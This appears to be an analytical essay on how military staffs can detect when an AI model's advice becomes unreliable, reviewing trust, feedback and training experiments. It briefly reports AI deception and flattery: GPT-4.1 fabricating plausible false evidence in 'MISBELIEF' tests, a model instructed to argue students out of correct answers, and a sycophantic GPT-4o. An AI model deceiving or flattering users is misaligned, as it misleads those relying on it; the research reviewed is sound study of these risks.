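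In a US Air Force Research Laboratory experiment, 130 American adults supervised a model that sorted photographs into cats and dogs (Harris, Capiola and colleagues, *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*). They had 18 seconds to check each grid of 15 pictures and lost 25 cents for every error left on the screen. Each grid contained five mistakes, all marked with a yellow border for low confidence. The mistakes shown to half the participants were misclassified cats and dogs, while those shown to the other half were squirrels and other small mammals, which the participants knew the model couldn't classify.

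The squirrels should have been the easy version, since they were visibly strange and the display pointed this out. Those participants said they understood better how the model worked, and they made each correction faster, but they corrected fewer mistakes. Harris and colleagues had predicted that they would correct more. People can evidently feel they understand a model's limits better while performing worse, which is a reason not to judge a warning system by asking officers whether they like it.

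*Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (2022) argues for adjusting a model's advice to suit how people respond to it, even if the stated confidence no longer matches the model's accuracy. This could help where people give advice too little weight. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that participants in an online fact-checking experiment underweighted the AI's advice, mostly because they overrated the quality of their own information. But participants also put in less effort when the AI was confident. A designer who exaggerates confidence so that people give the advice more weight therefore risks reducing their own checking. In war, the exaggeration would continue after the model had lost the accuracy that justified it.

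### Why the results differ

People need a reason to disagree with a model, and subject knowledge can give them one. In Liu and colleagues' pilot interviews, participants overruled the model when its reasons offended their intuitions. One rejected a prediction because drug offences seemed minor. Such intuitions lower agreement with the model, but they can be unreliable. Unaided people were right about young defendants only 55% or 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The same researchers suggest that people relied on the model when judging short biographies because they had too little text to feel sure. Officers could also rely on a model more when working outside their field, like the artillery officer at the Marine Corps college who consulted the model more readily on logistics.

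The nursing participants were misled despite their knowledge, probably because they saw the prediction before they had formed a view of their own. That can't be the only cause, though, because Fregosi and colleagues had everyone answer before seeing the advice, and confident wrong advice still led some people to change correct answers.

Unfamiliar cases also differ in how strange they look. People easily spot a squirrel among cats, but a defendant aged 23 seems ordinary, even with the age on the screen, unless they know that the model learned only from older people. Most unfamiliar cases in a headquarters will probably be hard to notice for the same reason. For example, radio silence will look like a quiet night to an officer who doesn't know that the radios were on in every exercise.

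Strange advice can alert people too, but the experiments by di Prisco and Dello Russo suggest that it does so mainly while they still understand what is happening. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that when people get little feedback on a model's performance, they judge the model as a whole by how often it agrees with them on cases where they feel sure. A staff might therefore come to trust its model on routine supply questions, where agreement is easy, and still trust it when the brigade disappears.

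It is uncertain how far these findings apply to officers, because most participants were laypeople who spent a few minutes on a task with little at stake. Officers know their subject, can confer, and may use the same model for months. They may notice more than laypeople did, or they may trust the model more and be slower to doubt it. The nursing experiment suggests that training alone does not guarantee that people will notice, but it is only one experiment, and it used historical patient records.

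The predictors also differ from a language model in ways that probably matter. They gave a label or a number, while a language model gives reasons in fluent prose, and explanations raised agreement with wrong answers in Kim and colleagues' experiment. The simple models were wrong about nearly half of the young defendants, so participants had many errors to find. A current language model would make far fewer on most staff questions, and people may look less carefully for rare errors. Its errors may also be ones an officer would have made, which the officer is least likely to catch. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) compared how people and image-recognition systems fail on distorted pictures, and models that combine vision and language matched human errors most consistently. The sizes of these effects therefore shouldn't go into a military estimate. But the basic finding, that people don't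 reliably become more careful when a model faces cases unlike its training data, has enough support that a staff should not assume the opposite.

### Would automatic warnings help with a language model?

If people can't be relied on to notice unfamiliar cases, software might detect them and either warn users or pass the cases to a person. In simulations, *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (2023) found that a system that sent unfamiliar cases to people did better when the new data differed severely from the training data. One test trained a model on handwritten digits and then gave it photographs of house numbers. The simulation assumed that people read both about equally well. That assumption is reasonable for digits but much less so for an enemy's new tactics, which an officer may interpret no better than the model does.

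The warnings tested by DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues worked on listed features with known ranges, so a program could immediately detect any value outside them. Nobody has such a list for a language model. Its training text is enormous, and a report that tanks are being loaded onto rail wagons uses ordinary words to describe something armies have done for more than a century. Even for images, the usual definitions of an out-of-distribution case have little to do with what people perceive, according to *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*. A warning based on those definitions might miss cases that baffle an officer and flag cases that seem normal.

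Models don't always make more errors on unfamiliar cases, as some of Byun and Wilder's forecasting topics showed. Warning people about a case the model handles well is a false alarm, and it can lead them to reject good advice, an effect Fregosi and colleagues measured. Rules for when to call in a person can also fail in the conditions they are meant for. Pearson, Alves and colleagues, in *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, point out that these rules depend on estimates of how reliable the model and the people are, and that distribution shift makes those estimates worse. They recommend switching between several rules as uncertainty changes.

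A staff could define what is unfamiliar to itself rather than to the model. It knows the conditions of its own exercises, such as working radios and flying drones, so a simple program could flag any answer given when one of them no longer holds. Lai and colleagues tested something similar in online moderation. They asked 240 crowdworkers to write keyword rules marking the comments on which a model that detects abusive language could be trusted. The rules raised the model's precision, the share of reported comments that really were abusive. When the model had been trained on comments from the same community, combining it with the rules also worked better than keyword filtering alone. When it had been trained on other data, the rules still helped, but keyword filtering alone did better. Ordinary people can therefore mark in advance where a model can be trusted, though this may not be enough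 if the model fits the new setting badly.

After a system flags a doubtful case, what it shows the person who takes over also matters. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions that a system had passed to people because the model's confidence was low. The model was wrong on 76 of them. When people saw its two leading answers, they adopted its suggestion 77% of the time if it was right and 61% of the time if it was wrong. Seeing the answers helped a good deal on the questions the model had got right and made no meaningful difference on the rest. An officer who receives a doubtful case with the model's answer still on the screen therefore doesn't give the staff a fully independent opinion. Hiding the answer would make the opinion independent, but the officer would lose the help it gives when it is right.

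Warnings also change how people treat answers that have no warning. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) told people how an AI system performed on particular groups of cases. When the descriptions covered groups where the system did badly, people relied on it more for cases without a description. This is reasonable if the warnings cover most of the system's errors. At Minab, some officers reportedly expected the targeting software to flag outdated entries, and took the absence of a flag as evidence that an entry was current.

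Deception makes it dangerous to trust an answer because it came without a warning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives 1,000 answers in a war. It is wrong on 40% of the 200 unfamiliar cases and 10% of the other 800. A warning program flags 80% of the unfamiliar cases and 10% of the others, so the staff sees 240 warnings, and 12% of the 760 unflagged answers are wrong. Now suppose the enemy uses decoys and false signals in 100 of the ordinary-looking cases, and the model gets 90% of those wrong. These cases still look ordinary, so the program still flags only 10% of them. The staff again sees 240 warnings, but 21% of the unflagged answers are now wrong, and about half of those errors are in the cases the enemy manipulated.

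| Invented war | Warnings | Flagged answers that are wrong | Unflagged answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deception | 240 | 30% | 12% |
| Deception in 100 cases | 240 | 33% | 21% |

When the enemy is using deception, an endorsement, meaning a message that a case is typical, would be worse than no message. In the experiment by DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues, endorsements helped people because typical cases were safer. But an enemy who keeps radios transmitting and supply trucks running around an empty assembly area is trying to make the case look typical, and a program that endorsed it would reinforce the deception. A staff that expects deception could use the warnings without the endorsements, accepting a smaller improvement on cases that involve no deception.

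## How fast can people relearn a cue with the feedback war gives them?

Officers who fail to notice that a model is facing an unfamiliar situation can still learn from its mistakes if they find out which answers were wrong. In a laboratory, where the truth appears on the screen after every answer, most people can learn what a new cue means in a few minutes. In war, officers find out late whether an answer was right, and for some answers they never find out.

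### What people learn when they see every result

*Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested how well people learn what an AI's confidence figure means. Each of 200 online participants judged fifty AI answers. They watched coloured dots move for one second, saw which colour the AI chose as more numerous and its confidence, and decided whether the AI was right. The screen immediately showed whether they had judged correctly. Both colours in fact had the same number of dots, so only the confidence figure could help. The AI was right half the time.

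The meaning of the figure differed between four groups. A participant who read it perfectly would have judged 97% of the answers correctly.

| What the AI's confidence meant | Correct in first ten judgements | Correct in last ten |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: usually right above 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident: usually right only above 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident: usually right above 25% | 62% | 88% |
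| Reversed: usually right below 50% | 42% | 69% |

People learned to discount inflated confidence almost completely, but they found reversed confidence much harder to learn. In the reversed group, 44% did not learn, correctly judging no more than 60% of the last twenty answers, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups.

Li and Steyvers explain the learning with two quantities that change with experience. Baseline trust, b, is how far a person trusts the AI whatever confidence it states. Sensitivity, w, is how much that trust rises with the stated confidence. If c is the stated confidence and v is the person's own estimate that the answer is right, then:

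log(v ÷ (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c ÷ (1 − c))

The logarithms convert each probability into log odds, a scale on which 50% is zero. After each answer, the person compares v with the result, g, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. The gap between them is the surprise, and both quantities move by a fraction of it:

new b = b + α × (g − v)

new w = w + β × (g − v) × log(c ÷ (1 − c))

The learning rates α and β differ from person to person and between right and wrong answers. On average, participants began with b at 0.60 and w at 0.69. Someone with those values takes a stated 90% to mean about 89%, and a stated 10% to mean about 29%. Suppose the AI then gives a wrong answer with 90% confidence, and both learning rates are 0.2 (an invented figure). The person now takes 90% to mean about 75%, and 10% to mean about 44%. A single confident mistake therefore makes the person trust low-confidence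 answers more, which is the right adjustment if the cue has reversed.

In the reversed group, those who learned ended with a sensitivity of −2.15, so they trusted the AI less the more confident it sounded. The others ended near zero, meaning they had stopped using the AI's stated confidence. That is safer than continuing to believe it, but it wastes a cue that had become very informative. In the model, the difference comes mainly from how people reacted to errors. When the AI was wrong, learners adjusted their sensitivity about thirty times as fast as the others.

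The experiment's conditions favoured quick relearning. The AI made about 25 mistakes in a session that took most people around nine minutes, so participants had plenty to learn from. They also arrived with only an everyday assumption that confidence goes with accuracy. An officer may enter a war after weeks of exercises that confirmed this assumption, and Li and Steyvers didn't test how long people take to unlearn a cue they have practised.

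### When the truth comes late, partly or never

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) withheld the results from some participants. In one experiment, students discussed five reasoning questions with a language model. For the first four, the model argued either for the right answer every time or for the wrong answer every time. For the fifth, it always argued against the student's answer, which was correct. Students were, on average, 95% sure of that answer.

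| Share of students whom the model talked out of the right answer | After four right answers | After four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Students saw the correct answer each time | 67% | 21% |
| Students never saw it | 38% | 48% |

With feedback, students became much warier of the model that had misled them. Without it, four errors in a row made no measurable difference, since the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be chance. The highest figure in the table comes from students who had good feedback and had correctly learned that the model was reliable. Two thirds of them then switched to its wrong answer on a question they had already got right. A staff that has just finished a successful exercise could make the same mistake.

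People who vaguely sense that a model is wrong may still follow its advice. In an earlier experiment without feedback, students rated the always-wrong model as mistaken more often than the always-right one, yet followed its final advice about as often (89% against 90%). The researchers had instructed the model to be persuasive, unlike the models a staff would normally use, so these effects may differ in size for a staff.

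Late feedback is hard to use because people have made several other decisions in the meantime. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026), 26 people commanded one side of a naval battle game. One AI adviser recommended how many aircraft to use for defence, and another how many to use for attack. Players made a decision once a minute for up to seven minutes and then saw the final score. They changed their approach more after bad results than after good ones, but often failed to identify the decision that had caused the failure, or blamed the wrong adviser. The sample is small, and the delay was only minutes, whereas a headquarters that loses a bridge may have to work out which estimate of the enemy, fuel figure or order from the previous three days was at fault.

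Partial feedback also misleads because which answers a staff can check depends on its own choices. If a convoy avoids a road that the model reported as mined, nobody finds out whether the mines were there, but they do find out if the convoy uses a road that the model reported as clear. Officers may therefore learn much more about the model's false reassurances than about its false alarms.

### Agreement as a substitute for results

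Lu and Yin found that when people can't see whether a model is right, they judge it by how often it agrees with them. In the first of three experiments, crowdworkers predicted which people at a speed-dating event wanted to meet again. Each participant worked with one of three models for the first twenty predictions, all on cases where most people feel sure. Each model was right 70% of the time, but one agreed with the majority view on 40% of cases, another on 70% and the third on all of them. Nobody received any feedback. On ten further cases, chosen because people feel unsure about them, all three models gave identical advice. Participants followed it more if their model had agreed with them earlier, whether the advice was right or wrong.

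Agreement is a sensible guide if the officer and the model make mistakes independently. Suppose (with invented numbers) that an intelligence officer judges correctly whether the tank brigade has left on 80% of mornings, that the model does so on 70%, and that their errors are unrelated. They agree on 62% of mornings, and 90% of their shared answers are right. Now suppose that on one morning in five the enemy plants a false report that both read and believe. They agree on 70% of mornings, because they always agree when the report fools them both, but only 64% of their shared answers are right. An officer who follows this rule has reason to trust the model more because it agrees more often, even though their shared answers are now less reliable.

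Forming a view before reading the model's answer doesn't solve this, because the officer's view may be based on the same report as the answer. Comparing the two is more useful if the officer has used different sources.

A third experiment by Lu and Yin suggests that people working outside their own field are especially likely to rely too much on a model. When participants had mostly agreed with a model on cases they were unsure about, disagreeing with it on cases they were sure about did not measurably reduce their reliance. A logistics officer who has agreed with the model's intelligence summaries without being sure of them may therefore keep relying on it after noticing that it got something wrong about trucks.

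Their second experiment is more encouraging. Between the two sets of cases, participants learned the model's overall accuracy so far, either 50% or 80%. After seeing this single figure, they relied more on the more accurate model, and earlier agreement no longer had a clear effect. To use this method, a staff would need a way to get the accuracy figure.

### Trust brought over from another task

A staff uses the same model for many kinds of work, and results come back much faster for some than for others. Officers may know by evening whether a fuel estimate was right, so they may base their trust in the model on its fuel estimates and then apply that trust to its predictions of the enemy's plans.

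*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) measured this kind of carry-over. In the study, 240 people used a simulated AI whose answers the researchers had written in advance. Each participant used it for three tasks in random order: checking grammar, where it was right 30% of the time; planning a day's travel (60%); and answering questions about pictures (90%). After each of the ten items in a task, participants saw the correct answer, then estimated how likely the AI was to get the next one right.

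People who finished one task with an estimate ten points higher started the next with an estimate about three points higher, or about four by a simpler analysis. On these figures, an officer who finishes supply work believing the model is right 95% of the time would start intelligence work with an estimate about 9 to 12 points higher than an officer who believes it is right 65% of the time.

Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational, since the tasks were unrelated. That is a little harsh, because a system that is careless in one task may well be careless in another, and people had no evidence about the new task when they began it. Their slowness to correct their estimates afterwards is stronger evidence of a problem. Within each task, people revised their beliefs in the right direction but only about half as far as Bayes' rule required, even with immediate feedback. If the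 evidence justified a fall from 80% to 70%, they typically stopped at about 75%.

### How many checks it takes to detect a rise in errors

A staff could keep a written tally of the answers it checks, instead of relying on impressions, to see whether the model has got worse. The statistician Abraham Wald devised a test in the 1940s that suits deciding how many answers to check, because the staff can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

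Suppose that the model was wrong 10% of the time in exercises, and the staff wants to know whether it is now wrong 30% of the time. It accepts a 5% risk of raising a false alarm and a 5% risk of missing a real rise. The staff starts a score at 1 and updates it after every check:

- A wrong answer is three times as likely if the rate is 30% as if it is 10%, so it multiplies the score by 3.
- A right answer has a 70% chance in one case and a 90% chance in the other, so it multiplies the score by 7/9.
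- At 19 (95 ÷ 5) the staff concludes that errors have risen. At 1/19 it concludes that they haven't.

Three errors in the first four checks are enough for an alarm, and twelve right answers in a row are enough to dismiss one.

The average length of the test can be estimated by taking natural logarithms, which turn the multiplications into additions. If the error rate is 30%, each check adds an average of 0.3 × log 3 + 0.7 × log(7/9), which is 0.330 − 0.176, or 0.154. The upper limit is log 19, or 2.94, and the lower one is −2.94. The test ends at the upper limit 95% of the time and at the lower one 5% of the time, so the average total is 0.95 × 2.94 − 0.05 × 2.94, or 2.65. Dividing 2.65 by 0.154 gives about 17 checks. The true average is slightly higher, because the score usually goes past the limit.

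If the staff can check only one answer in ten, the model will have given about 170 answers by then. About 51 of them will have been wrong, and the staff will have caught about five of those. A busy headquarters may get 170 answers in a day, but the section that asks one question each morning about the tank brigade would need more than five months.

The same method gives the other rows of this table, which use the same 5% risks.

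| Rise in the error rate | Checks needed on average | Answers given by then, if one in ten can be checked |
|---|---|---|
| All answers, 10% to 30% | 17 | 170 |
| All answers, 1% to 3% | 200 | 2,000 |
| Unhedged answers only, 3.6% to 12.5% | 37 | 370 |

In the second row, a threefold rise in errors takes far longer to detect in a better model, because each check is less likely to find a mistake. The third row uses the rates from the invented war described earlier in which errors grew but hedging still worked as a cue. A staff that checks only hedged answers would never collect that evidence.

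These figures assume that the rate jumps when the test begins and then stays constant, that errors are independent, that the staff chooses at random which answers to check, and that the checks are correct. War makes each of these assumptions less likely to hold. Officers will tend to check what is easy to check, and a single false report can cause a run of errors.

Deception undermines the last assumption most. Suppose the enemy's decoys also fool the check on a third of the wrong answers, so that a true error rate of 30% looks like 20%. By Wald's formulas, the test then takes about 31 checks on average and misses the change about 40% of the time instead of 5%.

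People without such a test seem to do worse, even with perfect feedback. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, reanalysed experiments in which students classified ships with an automated aid and, after seeing each correct answer, estimated how likely the aid was to be right next time. In one condition, the aid's error rate rose without notice from 10% to 30% for forty ships, more than twice the number of checks that Wald's test needs on average. The researchers compared how well several models of learning fitted the students' estimates. Among students in that condition for whom one model clearly fitted best, 47% fitted a model with no learning, compared with 26% when errors rose to 50% instead.

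The comparison isn't entirely fair to the students. The experimenters told them at the start that the aid had been right 90% of the time, and the statistical method favours simple theories, so some of that 47% may have adjusted slightly. But the theory that did best overall across the experiments suggests why people struggle. In this theory, people keep a slow estimate that each result barely changes and a fast one that changes sharply after the latest result, and they switch to the fast one when the two are far apart. They may therefore overreact to a single recent mistake and still miss a gradual decline over a month.

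### Answers that no outcome can score

Any tally requires someone to judge which answers were wrong. In *From Reliability to Fit*, a US Army War College commentary, Pfaff (2026) argues that this may never be possible for plans and estimates of enemy intent. A plan that failed may still have been the best one available, and a plan that worked may have relied on a chance pattern in the data. Pfaff borrows a distinction between puzzles, which have a right answer that more data can help find, and mysteries, which don't. The tank brigade's position tonight is a puzzle, while what its commander will do if a bridge collapses is a mystery that even the commander may not be able to answer.

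Acting on an estimate can also make it hard to tell whether the estimate was right. If the model predicts an attack in the north, the staff reinforces the north, and no attack comes, the model may have been wrong or the reinforcements may have deterred the enemy.

Pfaff therefore proposes judging how well the whole system of people, software, data and procedures fits the battlefield. The system has representational fit if it detects the relevant information and presents it accurately and clearly, without requiring too much effort. It has inferential fit if it produces plausible, coherent explanations that suit the context and help people act. It has adaptive fit if those explanations support timely decisions and the system revises them in response to feedback. Commanders and staffs would assess all three in every decision cycle and watch for drift.

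Staffs could observe some of this in time. By the end of the day, officers can tell how old their reports are, which sensors have gone silent and whether they can find the information they need. They can also measure how long a contradictory report takes to change the staff's assessment. If a patrol reports at six in the morning that an assembly area is empty, and the evening summary still places a brigade there without mentioning the patrol, something is wrong with the system even if the brigade turns out to be there.

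Checking whether the information is accurate requires the same ground truth that staff lacked when judging reliability. Plausibility and coherence can be assessed within minutes, but a skilled deceiver tries to make false evidence plausible and coherent, as GPT-4.1 did in the MISBELIEF tests. A staff that believes such evidence could score its inferential fit as excellent. Judging whether a revision made the assessment better or worse also depends on knowing outcomes. Fit therefore seems more useful for catching a slow, stale or incoherent system than a deceived one, and the commentary sets no thresholds a commander could use to judge when drift has gone too far.

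Pfaff compares trust in such a system to trust in one's senses, and notes that a predator needs to catch only enough prey to survive. But a predator finds out after every chase whether it caught its prey, and people using such a system in war may not get feedback that clear.

A staff can get some of that feedback by asking the model what should happen soon if its estimate of the enemy's intent is right. If the enemy means to cross the river this weekend, for example, bridging vehicles should move forward by Wednesday and fuel by Thursday. Officers can score those predictions within days, although an enemy planning a feint would move the vehicles too. Five predictions drawn from one estimate will tend to succeed or fail together, so they should count as fewer than five independent checks in Wald's test.

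## Can recognition of unfamiliar ground be taught?

Feedback in war is slow and incomplete, so it would help if officers learned beforehand how to tell when a situation is too unfamiliar for a model to be reliable. Researchers have tried to teach this with lists of a model's known failures, general lessons on how such models go wrong, practice at finding a system's faults, and warnings. They taught civilians, mostly in one short session, so the results are only indirect evidence of what a staff course lasting weeks could do.

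A course can cover only failures that somebody has already seen. If an instructor teaches officers that the model misjudges river crossings, and the war's first surprise is a tank brigade leaving by rail, the lesson helps only if the officers learned something more general from it. So it matters a great deal whether researchers tested learners on a kind of failure the course had not covered, and in most experiments they did not.

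### Choosing which failures to teach

No instructor has time to teach every mistake a model has made. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, propose two measures for choosing among them. They sort test questions into groups and calculate for each group:

coverage = wrong answers in the group ÷ all the model's wrong answers

error ratio = wrong answers in the group ÷ right answers in the group

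Suppose (with invented numbers) that a model gives 1,000 answers in a series of exercises and gets 100 of them wrong.

| Kind of question | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River crossings | 30 | 30 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Fuel and ammunition | 360 | 40 | 40% | 0.11 |
| Rail movements | 1 | 4 | 4% | 4.00 |
| Everything else | 509 | 26 | 26% | 0.05 |

A rule against using the model for river crossings would have prevented 30 errors but also lost 30 right answers. The same rule for fuel and ammunition would have prevented 40 errors but lost 360 right answers. Rail movements have by far the highest error ratio, but they came up only five times, so an instructor with only an hour would probably leave them out. If the enemy then moves mostly by rail, the officers will have missed the lesson they needed. A kind of question that never came up has no coverage, and Stringham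 and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can discover or teach a failure that is missing from the test data.

Better models may also have fewer error patterns to list. Stringham and colleagues grouped 4,900 school maths problems by the skill required, and counted a group as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning that at least one answer in three was wrong. GPT-3.5 had five such groups, which contained 37.6% of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o had one, which contained 11.2%. A GPT-4o user who had learned the whole list would still have had no warning of almost nine errors in ten. Two models and one set of problems don't establish a trend, and grouping the problems differently might have revealed more patterns. But if the trend is real, lists will be even less useful with the models of late 2026.

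### Lessons that helped with one task and not another

*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) is the fullest attempt to teach from such a list. Its software looks for clusters of similar cases in which people tend to use a model when they should ignore it, or the reverse. A language model then writes a short description of each cluster, such as uncongested highways at night. In each lesson, learners tried one case from a cluster and found out whether they and the model had been right. They then read the description, with advice to use or ignore the model in such cases. Afterwards they repeated the lessons they had got wrong.

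One group of participants looked for traffic lights in blurred road photographs with help from an image-recognition model. Another group answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5.

| Share of answers that were right | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with the model, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
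| People with the model, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |

The lessons raised accuracy on the photographs from 77.2% to 82.6%, and people who had taken them did better than either people or the model alone. Whether the descriptions caused the improvement is less clear. Another group practiced with feedback but no descriptions, on cases chosen by a different program, and scored 80.4%. With about 50 people in each group, that score isn't clearly different from either of the other two.

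The lessons made no difference on the exam questions, where the helper was a language model. Mozannar and colleagues point out that GPT-3.5 gave a one-sentence explanation with each answer, and many of these expressed uncertainty, so people already had a cue to its mistakes. Stringham and colleagues suspect that the lessons themselves were poor. They tested how well Mozannar and colleagues' software could recover failure patterns that were already known, and its best average score was 3.25 out of 5, where 3 means a moderate match. Showing GPT-4o all the mistakes and asking what they had in common scored as high as 4.47.

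In both tasks, the test cases came from the same collections as the lessons. The gain with the photographs is therefore evidence that people can learn where a model fails on familiar material, but it doesn't show how they would respond to failures on unfamiliar material.

### Recognising a failure and solving the problem

Stringham and colleagues also object that Mozannar and colleagues judged the lessons by counting right answers. Someone may recognize that GPT-3.5 will probably fail on a question but not know the answer either. If that person rejects the model's help and guesses, this measure will show no benefit, even though the lesson worked.

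They therefore reused the questions and lessons but gave 20 people an easier task, which was to say whether they would use the model for each question, would avoid it, or were unsure. After the lessons, 18 of the 20 did better, and the average improvement was large. The evidence is limited because everyone answered the same 20 questions before and after, and no comparison group answered them twice without lessons. The scoring also rewarded choices that fitted the lessons, so some of the gain may come from remembering the lessons rather than understanding the model. And the participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends, recruited after most crowdworkers in a small pilot misunderstood the task.

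A small experiment in Estonia suggests that people can recognise a wrong answer and still struggle to find the right one. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, gave 36 students in their last year of school eight maths puzzles, each with an answer from ChatGPT. Half the answers were wrong. Students who rejected an answer then had to choose from four others. Of the 69 times they rejected a wrong answer, they then chose the right one 22 times (32%), when guessing would have given 25%.

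Rejecting a model's answer improves a decision only if the staff has something better to replace it with. Suppose (with invented numbers) that in unfamiliar cases the model is right 40% of the time and an officer working alone is right 30% of the time. An officer who spots every unfamiliar case and uses their own estimate instead will make more mistakes than one who always accepts the model's answer.

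But officers in a headquarters have choices that a quiz doesn't offer. An officer who doubts the model's claim that the brigade is still in the wood can ask for another source, or advise the commander to keep the reserve uncommitted for a few hours. The staff can also favor a plan that works whether or not the brigade has left. Recognition is worth teaching even to officers who can't solve the case themselves, as long as they have the time and means to act on their doubt.

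Using the model may also weaken a staff's ability to solve a case alone. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people judged true and false claims over four weeks, partly with a chatbot's help. They did much better while the chatbot was helping. When they judged claims alone just afterwards, their accuracy fell by about 7.7 percentage points from one session to the next, and their accuracy at the start of each session fell by about 3.5 points. Tiredness after using the chatbot may explain part of the steeper fall. But a staff that relies on its model through a year of exercises could plausibly get better at recognising a bad estimate and still become less able to make a good one itself.

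### Topics the lessons left out

Stringham and colleagues' experiment comes closest here to testing people on untaught failures, because some questions came from subjects the lessons never named. The table shows how often people correctly predicted whether GPT-3.5 would succeed, for two of the subjects the lessons named and all six they didn't.

| Subject | Named in the lessons | Before | After |
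|---|---|---|---|
| Global facts | Yes | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | Yes | 60% | 92% |
| Business ethics | No | 67% | 83% |
| High-school computer science | No | 33% | 33% |
| Anatomy | No | 50% | 40% |
| High-school statistics | No | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | No | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | No | 64% | 12% |

People got worse at four of the six untaught subjects. Stringham and colleagues think people applied the lessons too broadly. For instance, people were taught that GPT-3.5 does well on sociology, and they seem to have applied this to moral scenarios. They predicted failure in 16 of their judgements on moral scenarios before the lessons, and in only 3 afterwards. The percentages for each subject are uncertain because they are based on few judgements, but the falls in moral scenarios and machine learning are too large to dismiss easily.

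The same thing could happen in a headquarters. An officer who has learned that the model is good at estimating road movements might trust its estimate for a rail movement too, since both involve moving a brigade. Without the lesson, the officer might have been more careful.

Five of the questions matched no failure pattern in the lessons, so the right answer was "unsure". People gave that answer 63% of the time after the lessons and never before them. The rise from zero means little, because before the lessons people had no patterns to compare the questions with. The 63% is more useful, as a rough measure of how well people know what their lessons don't cover. In more than a third of these judgements, they acted as though they knew whether to trust the model, although nothing they had learned gave them a basis for this.

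A general warning might be safer to apply widely than a lesson about particular subjects. Puppart and Aru report that in Chiang and Yin's 2021 experiment, a short text warning people that AI performs worse on new kinds of data significantly reduced over-reliance. An officer could apply that warning to a rail movement as easily as to a new jammer. But an officer who doesn't know which cases are new to the model could follow it only by distrusting everything.

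### Better judgement or more doubt?

Researchers have to check how often trainees follow right advice as well as wrong advice to tell whether a course has improved the trainees' judgement or only made them more doubtful.

Puppart and Aru had about half of their students first read a text on how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it well, with examples of its mistakes. The others read only a brief general introduction.

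| Students who read | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The brief introduction | 81% | 56% | 25 points |
| The full text | 63% | 49% | 14 points |

The fall in acceptance of wrong answers could easily be due to chance, but the larger fall in acceptance of right answers probably wasn't. If anything, the students who read the full text were worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, although they reported knowing more about how ChatGPT works and how to use it. The text described limits in general terms and did not prepare students for these particular puzzles, so the study was a fair test of whether a general lesson carries over to specific mistakes. However, the study was very small, and the students spent only about four minutes reading.

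Taking more time did not clearly help students tell right answers from wrong ones either. Those who deliberated longer accepted fewer wrong answers, but they also rejected more right ones.

Practice at finding faults might work better than reading about them. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tested this with 234 people who had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. An AI system gave its verdict on each review and highlighted the words that had influenced it most. In the practice phase, people worked through eight reviews, corrected the highlights that seemed misleading, and said whether the verdict was right. They immediately saw whether it was, and which highlights they had missed.

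Afterwards, people relied on the system less, but no more appropriately than before. He and colleagues suggest that seeing the system's weaknesses early led people to underestimate it, and that people who overrated their own ability may have made the effect stronger. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), an experiment with 249 people, also found that those who overestimated their own performance tended to rely too little on AI advice.

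The mix of practice cases may have contributed. He and colleagues wanted equal numbers of right and wrong verdicts, so the system was wrong in half the cases. That gives people plenty of mistakes to study, but it could also lead them to expect the system to be wrong half the time. An instructor who fills a staff course with the model's worst answers runs the same risk, and telling officers the model's real error rate might reduce it. The practice did not improve people's judgement even though the test involved no new kind of failure, only more hotel reviews like those they had practised with.

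Other results are more favourable. In experiments cited by Puppart and Aru, a five-minute text (Morrill and Noetel) and reminders to check the AI's information (Bo and colleagues) each reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. The text used in Estonia also took about five minutes to read, so length alone doesn't explain why the results differ. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) also reports that teaching students about AI improved how they regulated their use of a language model in a science task.

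### A warning about flattery

Models could also mislead officers by agreeing with them too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. A section that has told the commander for three days that the brigade is still in the wood may ask its model to check that estimate, and a sycophantic model would endorse it. The obvious precaution is to warn officers about this.

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested such warnings on 2,610 people. Each person discussed a real personal conflict with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to treat the user's behaviour as justified. One group saw no label. A second saw a banner throughout the conversation saying only that the chatbot was AI. The third group's banner added that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and the fourth group's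 also said that such agreement had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

The plain AI label had no detectable effect. The two stronger warnings made people trust the chatbot less, rate it as less objective, and say they were less likely to use it again. But people who saw these warnings were about as convinced they had been in the right as people who saw no label, and were no more willing to apologise or make amends.

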